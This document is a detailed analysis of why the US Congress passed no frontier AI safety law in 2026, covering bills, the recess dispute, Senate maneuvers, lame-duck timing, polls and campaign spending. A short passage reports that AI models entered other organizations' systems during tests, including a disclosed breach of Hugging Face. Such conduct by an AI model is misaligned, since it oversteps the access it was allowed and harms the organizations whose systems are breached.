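On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programs and safety rules for the largest models. If they had filed it as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), and any of their chairs could have held it up.

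Other Democrats rejected the draft the same day. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer chair the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democrats set up to prepare AI policy in case they won a majority. In the commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), they said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be the basis for productive talks. They had some reason to wait, since a Democratic majority could write its own bill in 2027. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

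The draft's most disputed provision would have overridden state rules on how developers build AI models. It would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Democrats from those states would have had to give up an existing state law for a federal one that might turn out weaker.

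Obernolte and Trahan dealt with the committee problem by splitting the draft. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, though Saxena also writes that each bill went to the committee responsible for its subject, so a few may have gone elsewhere. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported the act's introduction as a stand-alone bill on July 23.

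After the split, the research and education bills were no longer tied to the argument over state laws, but the safety bill had to advance without the more popular bills. Obernolte hoped to recombine them in time for a floor vote in December. By September 17 none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, and he called the process "frustratingly slow".

Even bills with support from both Obernolte and Lieu stalled. The two had led the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress. In April 2026 they introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals. Lieu had also cosponsored Obernolte's bill to protect AI whistleblowers, which went to committee in May 2025. Broadband Breakfast reports that neither the package nor the whistleblower bill had received a markup by late November.

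### Break-ins and a resignation

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, and Anthropic soon announced that its models had also entered other organizations' systems during tests. On August 10, during the House recess, House Democrats wrote to Speaker Johnson asking him to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly enough. Coxon believed both were in an uncontrolled race toward AI that could improve itself. Coxon also claimed that people building these models seriously believe AI could kill humanity within ten years, and that executives who sound moderate in public are very frightened in private, according to TRT Haber's *ABD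 Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that several current and former employees of the two companies then voiced similar fears.

The researchers' testimony seems to have moved members of Congress faster than the break-ins did. The demand to cancel the recess came only days after the researchers spoke out, but about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Part of that difference is due to the August recess, when members were away from Washington. A resignation is a fairly credible signal because the person gives up a good job, but Coxon's account of what executives say in private is harder to check than the break-ins, which Congress could have investigated with subpoenas and technical experts.

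### The letter asking the House to stay

The House had already shortened its autumn schedule by then. On September 1, Johnson told reporters that the House would work every scheduled day of the month. *House Republicans may stick around* (Wu, 2026) reported the next day that Representative Mike Simpson, an Idaho Republican, had also said "We're not leaving early". But on September 3, the leadership canceled the last two weeks of the September schedule.

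The House had just passed government funding through December 11, Johnson's top priority before the election according to ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes* (2026). Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, accused Johnson of trying to avoid a vote on releasing files about Jeffrey Epstein. Johnson was probably not trying to avoid AI legislation, because the cancellation came before Coxon's resignation and the demands that followed it.

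On September 11, House members were circulating a letter to Johnson drafted by Sam Liccardo and also signed by George Whitesides, Trahan and Lieu. They asked the House to return "immediately" and stay until Congress advanced "meaningful, bipartisan AI safeguards" (Solender, 2026, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*). The House was due back on September 14 for four days and would then be away until November 9. The signers' concerns included large cyberattacks and AI help with biological or chemical weapons (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Cancel Recess Over AI Safety Concerns*).

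The letter cited the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act as bills worth debating, but its signers did not insist on either. That made the letter easier to sign, so Lieu could join Trahan in demanding action even though he had rejected the draft that her bill came from. It also meant Johnson never had to explain what was wrong with a particular bill.

By September 16, 107 House members supported the demand, according to Liccardo's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. All were Democrats, although the safeguards they wanted were bipartisan. They made up about half the Democrats in the House and less than half of the 218 members needed to force a bill to the floor.

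Don Beyer led a group of ten members who sent a different letter the same day, urging leaders of both parties to take up AI legislation at once. Three of the ten were Republicans, Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* lists all ten. Confusing the two letters makes Republican support for canceling the recess look greater than it was. Some Republicans had reportedly proposed keeping the House in session that week, but they did not sign Liccardo's letter.

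Johnson gave several reasons for refusing. On CNN he said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. Two days later he said the companies could regulate themselves and warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the US lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But neither bill cited in the letter would impose a moratorium.

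He also said it felt like "a pointless exercise" to keep sending bills to the Senate when members could be campaigning, according to RedState's *House Going Home* (2026). The Senate had not finished several of his party's priorities, including a farm bill and a cryptocurrency bill. But that argument would justify skipping every vote, and the House was voting on other bills that same day.

Johnson then canceled the votes planned for September 17 as well. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, complained that the House had now dropped at least 63 scheduled voting days in this Congress, nine of them in September, CBS News reports. If Johnson had restored the last two weeks of September, the Energy and Commerce Committee would have had time for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act and perhaps a markup. Even then, the bill would almost certainly not have become law before the election, because it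 would still have had to pass the Senate.

### Kennedy's request in the Senate

On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a faster method that a single objection can block. The bill would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch. The companies would control the switch, which avoided the question of whether to trust a government agency with it.

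He had no other quick route. The ordinary process would have required 60 votes, about two working weeks if opponents used every delay, and a majority leader willing to spend that much floor time. John Thune, the majority leader, was still negotiating a different AI bill. Roll Call reported that his deputy, John Barrasso, had said the day before that he did not see any proposal far enough along for a vote. Kennedy said that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He thought his narrow bill was the only one with a chance.

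Paul objected, arguing that Congress should understand AI better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended rule could apply to search engines and medical software. A News quotes him asking, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?"

Kennedy could have fixed that problem fairly easily by borrowing the cost threshold in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would leave out nearly all specialized medical software. But that would not have addressed Paul's broader point that senators did not yet know enough to choose any requirement.

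Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay. His fear was reasonable, especially if colleagues could point to the committee as proof that they had acted. But if Kennedy was right that no broader bill could pass before January, a study during the autumn would have delayed very little and might have produced findings in time for the new Congress.

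The episode is weak evidence of how many senators wanted the bill, because one objection was enough to block it and any others who opposed it had no need to object. A News reports that "the US Senate" blocked the effort, but the only objection it describes is Paul's. Even without his objection, the bill would have needed approval from the House, which was leaving that day. Johnson had promised to bring members back if the Senate moved legislation, though he might not have kept that promise for an AI rule he considered unnecessary.

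### The electricity bill that did get a vote

The House passed one AI-related bill before it left, the Ratepayer Protection Act, which deals with the cost of powering data centers. The vote on September 16 was 417 to 3.

Two weeks earlier, its prospects had looked poor. Simpson said the House should debate AI data centers but doubted it could do so before the end of the year, Wu reported. But voters were increasingly worried about data centers, and by September 11 Johnson was planning a vote for the following week.

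The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need, but regulators could reject the idea. It would give developers no new safety duties. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, called the bill "a first step" that left out health, environmental harm and labor standards.

Even so, Democrats blocked it in the Senate on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). That was three votes short of the 60 that most bills need. A safety bill that divided both parties would have had a harder time than this mild bill, which had nearly unanimous House support.

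### After the election

The House returned on November 9 with five weeks of work scheduled. Democrats had won both chambers but would not control them until January, so each party had to weigh a December deal against the one it might get later.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but by December 4 there was no sign that the Energy and Commerce Committee had held one. Without a hearing or a markup, his plan to combine the pieces for a floor vote in December was close to impossible.

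Meanwhile, the bill was losing its bipartisan sponsorship, because Obernolte had not signed on to the revised outline that Trahan published on November 19. The revision let states keep stricter laws, which addressed the main Democratic complaint from June but gave up the uniform national rules that had appealed to Republicans. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), said Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in the new year instead of accepting the concessions negotiated in this Congress.

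Lieu wanted faster action on his own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and said on November 9 that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu was also drafting a broader bill on testing and audits that would compete with Trahan's.

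The Senate's main negotiation ran out of time as well. In September Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. They had not released its text, but it built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had moved through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz said his committee was working on a possible markup and that the question was whether the parties could agree, according to Roll Call.

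By November 20 Cruz was talking about the next Congress, when he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. The three may still produce a bill, but Thune will no longer control the Senate schedule and Cruz will no longer chair the committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of their talks. She opposes a light-touch approach and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. An agreement that leaves her out is now much less likely to get a markup.

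### Chip limits in the defense bill

Three bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China advanced after the election and were on their way into the annual defense bill by early December.

The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines. None of the three bills would require an American developer to test a model or contain it properly. They are relevant mainly because they show how an AI bill can pass in a few weeks at the end of a Congress.

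The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act in January by 42 to 2, but the defense bill that the House later passed contained no comparable limits on chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, then supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. Thune called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

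House and Senate leaders approved the three bills. The last consent they needed came from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, on December 3, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Negotiators had not released the final text of the defense bill by the next day, and both chambers still had to pass it. But Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the chip limits will probably become law if they stay in the text.

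A similar measure, the Gain AI Act, failed in 2025. It would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could, but Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out of that year's defense bill. The 2026 measure took the same route at the same time of year. The biggest change was that the scandal had weakened Nvidia and made congressional leaders more willing to act.

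A safety bill could in principle take the same route. The FRONTIER Act was poorly placed to do so because its committee had held no hearing on it and its two main sponsors no longer agreed on the text. Negotiators finishing a defense bill have little time to settle which state laws a new federal rule should override.

### Whether AI needs its own committee

With the safety bills stuck, some members tried to change who would write the next ones, an idea that had come up before. In December 2024 the House task force had made 85 recommendations, and Obernolte had asked Republican leaders to go further and set up a special AI committee, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *In the News*. Lieu privately made a similar proposal to Democratic leaders before the election.

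In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado pressed for a select committee on AI during the contest for Democratic leader. He withheld his endorsement from both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, and wrote to each proposing the committee. He said there was "a perception that we haven't done anything", the Associated Press reported. Three years earlier Schumer had formed a working group on AI, which in 2024 recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and on safeguards.

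Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of the House and Senate. According to Kasanmascheff, Van Hollen's plan would let existing committees keep working on near-term bills while the joint committee handled questions that fell under more than one of them. The plan would also have the full Senate vote sooner on bills with broad bipartisan support in committee.

The people who already had power over AI bills were less enthusiastic about a special panel. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics. Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Some incoming House chairs were also lobbying against the panel.

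The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but they also have a reasonable argument. Many select committees can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send a bill to the floor. Such a committee on AI would add a step, because the existing committees would still have to approve its proposals. Congress already has a working group's report and 85 recommendations from a task force, so it has little need for more. A committee that could write bills would be more useful, particularly since AI bills could otherwise pass through eight committees, but it would also take the most power from the chairs.

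Schumer, whom Democrats reelected as leader on December 1, had not said what he thought of a new Senate committee. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. As of December 4, according to AP, lawmakers had not agreed on a new Senate committee or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

### Which obstacles mattered most

There are four main explanations for why Congress passed no safety law: it had too little time, its members could not agree, its leaders did not want a law, or its committees obstructed one. Each is partly true. Comparing the measures that advanced with those that did not helps distinguish their effects.

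| Measure | Republican leaders' position | Agreement among members | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center electricity bill | House leaders scheduled a vote | 417 to 3 in the House | Passed the House; blocked in the Senate |
| Chip export limits | In favor by November | 42 to 2 in a House committee for one of the bills | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Eleven bills from the June draft | No House floor vote scheduled by mid-September | Enough to clear committee | Waiting for the floor in mid-September |
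| FRONTIER Act | Johnson saw no need for new rules | Split over state laws | No sign of a hearing by December 4 |

Lack of time is the weakest explanation for the House's record. The electricity bill went from doubtful to passed in two weeks, and the House gave up nine scheduled voting days in September alone. The year was not unusually short either. The Daily Beast's *MAGA House Republicans Give Themselves Even More Vacation* (2026), which counts session days more generously than Shutt did, put the House on course for 105 in 2026. It had 112 in 2022, when Congress passed a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research and the first major gun safety law in decades. Time was a more serious problem in the Senate, where floor procedure is slower.

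Committee rivalry also looks like a secondary obstacle so far. Splitting the June draft got most of it through committee within about two months. The chip bills needed approval from leaders and committee chairs in both chambers and got it within weeks once the leaders wanted a result. The incoming chairs' resistance to a new panel may cause more trouble in 2027, when Democrats can advance a bill and will have to decide who writes it.

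It is harder to tell whether disagreement among members or opposition from leaders mattered more, because each made the other worse. Members had less reason to settle their differences when Johnson was unlikely to allow a vote, and their disagreement gave him an easy excuse not to hold one. The eleven bills had cleared committee and still had no floor vote, which might suggest that leaders were the main obstacle. But Obernolte wanted to combine those bills with the safety rules later, so the delay may have been partly his choice.

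After the November election, Republicans knew they would have less influence in January. If their leaders had wanted a safety law that limited what states could do, this was their best chance to pass one. They used it to pursue chip limits and did not make a similar effort for the FRONTIER Act. According to AP's summary, the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March asked for action on children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, but not on preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models.

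Leaders' opposition probably kept safety bills off the House floor, and disagreement would probably have stopped most of them later anyway. In June leading Democrats rejected the only broad bipartisan draft, and by December its two sponsors had split over the same issue. A House vote in September would have forced members to take positions, but 60 senators would still have had to accept a rule on state laws that Democrats had not agreed on among themselves. President Trump, who has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, could then have vetoed the bill.

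The new Congress will be a better test because Johnson will no longer control the House schedule. If Democrats bring a frontier AI bill to the House floor by spring, his opposition was probably the main obstacle there in 2026. If they are still arguing over state laws, disagreement was the bigger problem. If three committees are fighting over a bill in April, rivalry between committees matters more than it appeared to in 2026. Nat Purser, who works for a group that wants mandatory audits, told AP she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because state laws are putting pressure on federal lawmakers. Any deal will still need some Republican votes in the Senate and a way past Trump's veto.

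## How recesses and elections affect whether laws pass

The House members who asked Johnson to cancel the recess assumed that more time in Washington would help an AI law pass. Kennedy thought the midterms ruled out almost any AI bill except his own. In both views, the calendar is a major obstacle, and counts of past laws provide some evidence on this. Congress passes most of its laws in election years, but a growing share of them pass after the election.

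### When Congress passes its laws

The National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers* lists laws by session, and each Congress has two annual sessions. In all 16 Congresses from 1993 to January 2025, the second session, held in an election year, produced more laws than the first. Election-year sessions produced 4,240 of the 6,302 laws, or about two-thirds.

The Washington Post's *Believe it or not, Congress gets more done in election years* (2014) found the same pattern in every Congress since 1947, even though members meet less often when they have to campaign. The House averaged 156 days in session in years without a federal election, 139 in midterm years and 129 in presidential years.

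The session totals don't show how many laws came after the election. Pew Research Center's *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive* (2026) counts laws by the date they became law, so it can show what share came on or after Election Day. That share was 11% in the Congress of 1987–88 and 61% (168 of 274 laws) in the Congress of 2023–24. The following figures combine Pew's counts with the Archives' session totals for the eight Congresses from 2009 to January 2025.

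| Period | Laws | Laws per month |
|---|---|---|
| Year without a congressional election | 752 | 8 |
| Election year, before Election Day | 947 | 12 |
| After Election Day | 1,014 | 63 |

Even before Election Day, Congress passed laws faster in election years than in the years between them. The current Congress has been an exception, with 72 laws from its 2025 session and only 49 more by mid-October 2026. Part of the reason is that 23 of its laws overturned Biden-era regulations, and Congress passed most of those in 2025.

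Many laws are trivial, so the Pew Research Center also reads each one and classifies it as substantive or ceremonial. A substantive law has some practical effect, however small, and Pew's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* explains that even correcting a typing error counts. A ceremonial law might name a post office or authorize a commemorative coin. By this generous test, 109 of the current Congress's first 121 laws were substantive.

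Congress passes a large share of its substantive laws in lame-duck sessions. DeSilver (2014), in *How productive are lame duck Congresses?*, found that the 2010 session produced 26% of its Congress's laws and 29% of its substantive ones. In 2012, both figures were about 31%. Lame-duck sessions also produce many ceremonial laws. The National Archives' *118th Congress* shows that more than 40 of the 168 laws enacted after the 2024 election named post offices, and another made the bald eagle the national bird.

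A count of laws also doesn't show how much is packed into a few of them. After the 2022 election, Congress enacted 148 laws totaling just over 4,000 pages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024). The defense bill and the annual spending package filled 3,425 of those pages. December is therefore mainly a good time for a sponsor to get a bill into a package, rather than to pass it on its own.

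### Why the timing does not show the cause

Most of the election-year increase in laws passed probably has little to do with elections, because election years are also the second year of each two-year Congress. The Government Affairs Institute's *Assessing Congressional Productivity* points out that members spend much of the first year reintroducing bills and repeating hearings. By the second year, many bills need only a final vote.

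The institute also criticizes the Post's measure, which counted laws by the chamber where the bill originated and included private laws that help a single person. By a better count, the number of laws still nearly doubled in election years, but the number of bills that each chamber passed rose only modestly. This suggests that in election years one chamber is often passing bills that the other has already passed.

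The rise in lame-duck lawmaking is similarly hard to interpret. If leaders hold a bill in September and pass it in December, the election has changed only the date of the law. A simple count can't distinguish that bill from one that passed only because members no longer feared the voters. But lame-duck sessions have not made up for the decline in lawmaking before elections. The Congresses that sat between 1987 and 2008 averaged 440 laws before Election Day, about twice the average since.

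Unusual events also affected some years. The lame-duck session of 1974 passed 138 substantive laws, the most of any that DeSilver examined, after Watergate had taken up much of Congress's time. The pandemic affected 2020. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30% between 1945 and 1994, but had no substantial effect on the number of other important laws.

### Four ways an election could matter

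Most obviously, recesses and elections reduce the number of voting days. The House's 2026 election break lasted about 53 days by the Congressional Research Service's method of counting, which ties 2014 for its longest since 2000. The lost time hurts a bill that still needs a hearing and a markup much more than one that is ready and has broad support, which the House can pass in an afternoon.

Extra time in session can achieve little when the parties disagree. In 2020, the Senate stayed in session until late October, mainly to confirm Justice Amy Coney Barrett, and broke for only 12 days before the election. The added days did not end that autumn's deadlock in Congress over how much to spend on pandemic relief, and a $900 billion relief bill passed only in December.

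Too few House voting days also seems like a weak explanation for the larger backlog of bills in 2026. In RedState's *Ouch* (2026), Johnson said the House had passed 1,000 measures in this Congress and almost 700 of them were waiting in the Senate. More House votes would have added to the measures waiting there.

Elections may also make members avoid risky votes. The House's first vote on the bank rescue, on September 29, 2008, offers unusually good evidence because it came only five weeks before an election. The election analyst Nate Silver counted 38 incumbents in close races, of whom eight voted for the bill and 30 against. The other members split almost evenly, 197 to 198. A gap that large is hard to explain without the election, though members in close races may also have differed in other ways, such as representing more moderate districts.

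For AI safety, though, it is unclear which vote is riskier for a member. One who opposed safeguards in September 2026 would have gone against public opinion, while one who supported them might have faced millions of dollars in attack ads. Leaders who oppose a popular bill can spare their members this choice by not holding a vote.

A party that expects to gain seats also has a reason to wait. Johnson blamed the backlog on Senate Democrats who "did not want to give the president or Republicans any more wins" before the election. He has an interest in saying so, and RedState, a conservative outlet, partly blamed Thune, the Republican who ran the Senate schedule. But Johnson's explanation fits the Democrats' incentives. Suppose a Democrat values a compromise AI law at 6 points and a stronger law, which the party might write after winning, at 10. Waiting is better only if the stronger law has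 more than a 60% chance of passing, and any harm in the meantime raises that threshold. The chance may well be lower, since the president can veto the law.

A party about to lose power has an incentive to pass bills before it does, even if it has to compromise. In 1980 Democrats lost the White House and the Senate, then used the lame-duck session to pass the Superfund law on toxic waste sites and a major Alaska conservation law. They accepted weaker versions of both because they expected to get less once the new Congress began in January.

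Deadlines are the part of the legislative calendar most likely to help a bill pass. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress passed regular or stopgap spending laws in 11 of the 13 lame-duck sessions since 2000. Funding deadlines are effective because everybody knows the date and knows that parts of the government shut down if Congress misses it. Nothing comparable happens on a known date if Congress fails to regulate frontier AI. Congress could create such a deadline by passing a temporary law, as the June draft would have done by limiting its override of state rules to three years.

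Congress has passed major safety laws in lame-duck sessions before, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, Superfund in 1980 and the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2010. In each case at least one chamber had passed a version before the election. No frontier AI safety bill had passed either chamber by December 2026, so Congress had no partly passed bill to complete in that year's lame-duck session. On this evidence, a September vote could have mattered even if it didn't immediately produce a law, because it might have given the Senate a bill to take up in December.

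### Four laws that passed in weeks

Congress can move much faster than its usual record suggests. The official introduction dates of fast laws can be misleading, because leaders often replace the text of an old bill with something unrelated. The Government Affairs Institute cites a bill to name an air traffic control tower in New Hampshire that became an increase in the debt ceiling. The table therefore measures time from when the proposal itself reached Congress.

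| Law | Official introduction | Proposal reached Congress | Signed | Days | Final House and Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | October 23, 2001 | September 19, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 37 | 357–66; 98–1 |
| Bank rescue | March 2007 | September 20, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 13 | 263–171; 74–25 |
| CARES Act | January 2019 | March 19, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 8 | Voice vote; 96–0 |
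| TikTok law | February 2023 | March 5, 2024 | April 24, 2024 | 50 | 360–58; 79–18 |

The PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, became law after five weeks of work. The final bill was officially introduced after the Bush administration had sent Congress a draft and each chamber had passed its own version, and it was enacted three days later.

The 2008 bank rescue is the best comparison for September 2026, because Congress had to act while its members wanted to be home campaigning. The Treasury asked for the power to buy $700 billion of troubled assets. The House rejected the bill on September 29 by 228 to 205, and the stock market fell sharply the same day. Two days later the Senate passed a new version with added tax breaks and a higher limit on deposit insurance. The House approved it on October 3 with 58 more votes than before, then left for the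 election. The timing was equally bad for both House votes, so the market's fall and the changes to the bill must explain most of the added support.

The CARES Act provided about $2 trillion in pandemic relief. Senate Democrats blocked it twice while the parties negotiated, and then every senator who voted supported it. It passed in an election year, but more than seven months before the general election.

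The TikTok law required the app's Chinese parent company to sell it or have it banned in the US. It is the only one of the four laws that passed without a sudden emergency. A House committee approved it 50 to 0 two days after its introduction, and the House passed it six days later, but it then stalled in the Senate. House leaders gave the company longer to sell, as Maria Cantwell, then chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, had asked, and put the measure in a $95 billion foreign aid package. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee again in 2027.

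In all four cases, the president wanted to sign the law, and leaders from both parties in both chambers supported it. Members also had a text they could vote on, and in most cases the executive branch had written much of it or helped write it. Three of the laws dealt with an emergency in which the harm from delay was visible within days. The TikTok measure was urgent because it was part of the aid package, which many members were determined to pass.

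These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often urgent bills pass. In December 2008, during a lame-duck session in the middle of a financial crisis, the House passed a rescue of the car industry that President Bush supported. The bill failed in the Senate because too few senators backed it.

Frontier AI safety bills had weaker prospects in 2026 than the car rescue had, because neither Trump nor Johnson saw a need for one. Some people in the field considered the Hugging Face breach an emergency, but it didn't visibly harm most voters. Congress would have had time to pass a short bill before the election if the President and the leaders of both parties had agreed on one in early September, though a law written that quickly might not work well.

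### What voters said about AI

In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing "too fast", while 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

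These answers support any particular law less than they may seem to. Someone could think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, chatbots or electricity prices. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are somewhat concerned with those who are very concerned, and people can be concerned about something without basing their vote on it. Neither question asked people to choose between safety rules and other priorities.

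An NBC exit poll found that 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so a voter who feared superintelligence and a voter angry about noise from a nearby data center would both be counted in the 56%. Advocates of regulation have nonetheless treated the result as a mandate.

News reports then made the result harder to interpret. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, write that in the same poll 23% called data centers crucial and 33% called them a major factor, but they don't mention AI in general. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers", which makes AI and data centers sound like one issue. Readers of these articles could form quite different ideas of what had worried voters.

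The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,000 adults surveyed in August opposed building data centers in their communities. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, which have little to do with whether a developer can contain its model. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

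Still, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But these voters may want rules on chatbots for children, or help for workers, before they want audits of frontier models.

Other issues mattered to more people than AI did. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and a similar share said the same of the cost of living. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports a different survey in which more than half called corruption "crucial". Voters could name any number of major factors, so the 56% figure for AI doesn't mean that AI decided half the votes.

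The local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they changed policy. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 measures on data center construction in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in all but one. House members had already passed the electricity bill in response to this complaint, and they could reasonably conclude from the election that voters wanted more legislation like it. It is plausible that voters also want frontier safety standards, but a poll would have to ask about that separately. A useful poll would ask voters whether they would support requiring outside approval for the most powerful models even if it delayed new products, and how much that would affect their vote.

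### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), citing federal records, reports that Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First Action, which favors stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

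| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| **Position** | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| **Midterm spending** | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| **Candidates elected to Congress** | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit, so the success rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence that it was more effective. A group can raise its success rate by giving money to candidates who would have won anyway. Most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in close races lost, according to a WIRED report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

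Leading the Future's most visible victory was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so it would be hard to show that Leading the Future's money decided the race. Two other authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

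The spending may have mattered more as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety. If that worked, some members stayed quiet and were never attacked, so a count of wins and losses would leave out their races. A better test would be whether members who faced a serious threat of spending signed on to safety bills less often than similar members who didn't. The two networks' spending was also modest by the standards of the election. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million and the crypto industry $166 million, and many of their candidates lost too.

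### The votes in the next Congress

The election gave Democrats control of both chambers, but not enough votes to make laws alone. Lau and colleagues' December 1 counts give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three seats unaccounted for, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The following arithmetic assumes that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Others needed |
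|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 31. Each Democrat who opposed the bill would raise the number of Republicans needed in that member's chamber by one. House Democratic leaders could lose the votes of 41 of their own members and still pass a bill without any Republicans.

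Some kinds of bill could realistically win four Republican senators. Hawley has sponsored mandatory testing and Kennedy a kill switch, so two have already supported binding rules of some sort. But they disagree about the details, and a bill designed to please one might lose the other. Republicans are also likely to ask for a federal law that overrides state ones. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), Congress is unlikely to override state laws broadly, because Democrats have generally treated federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

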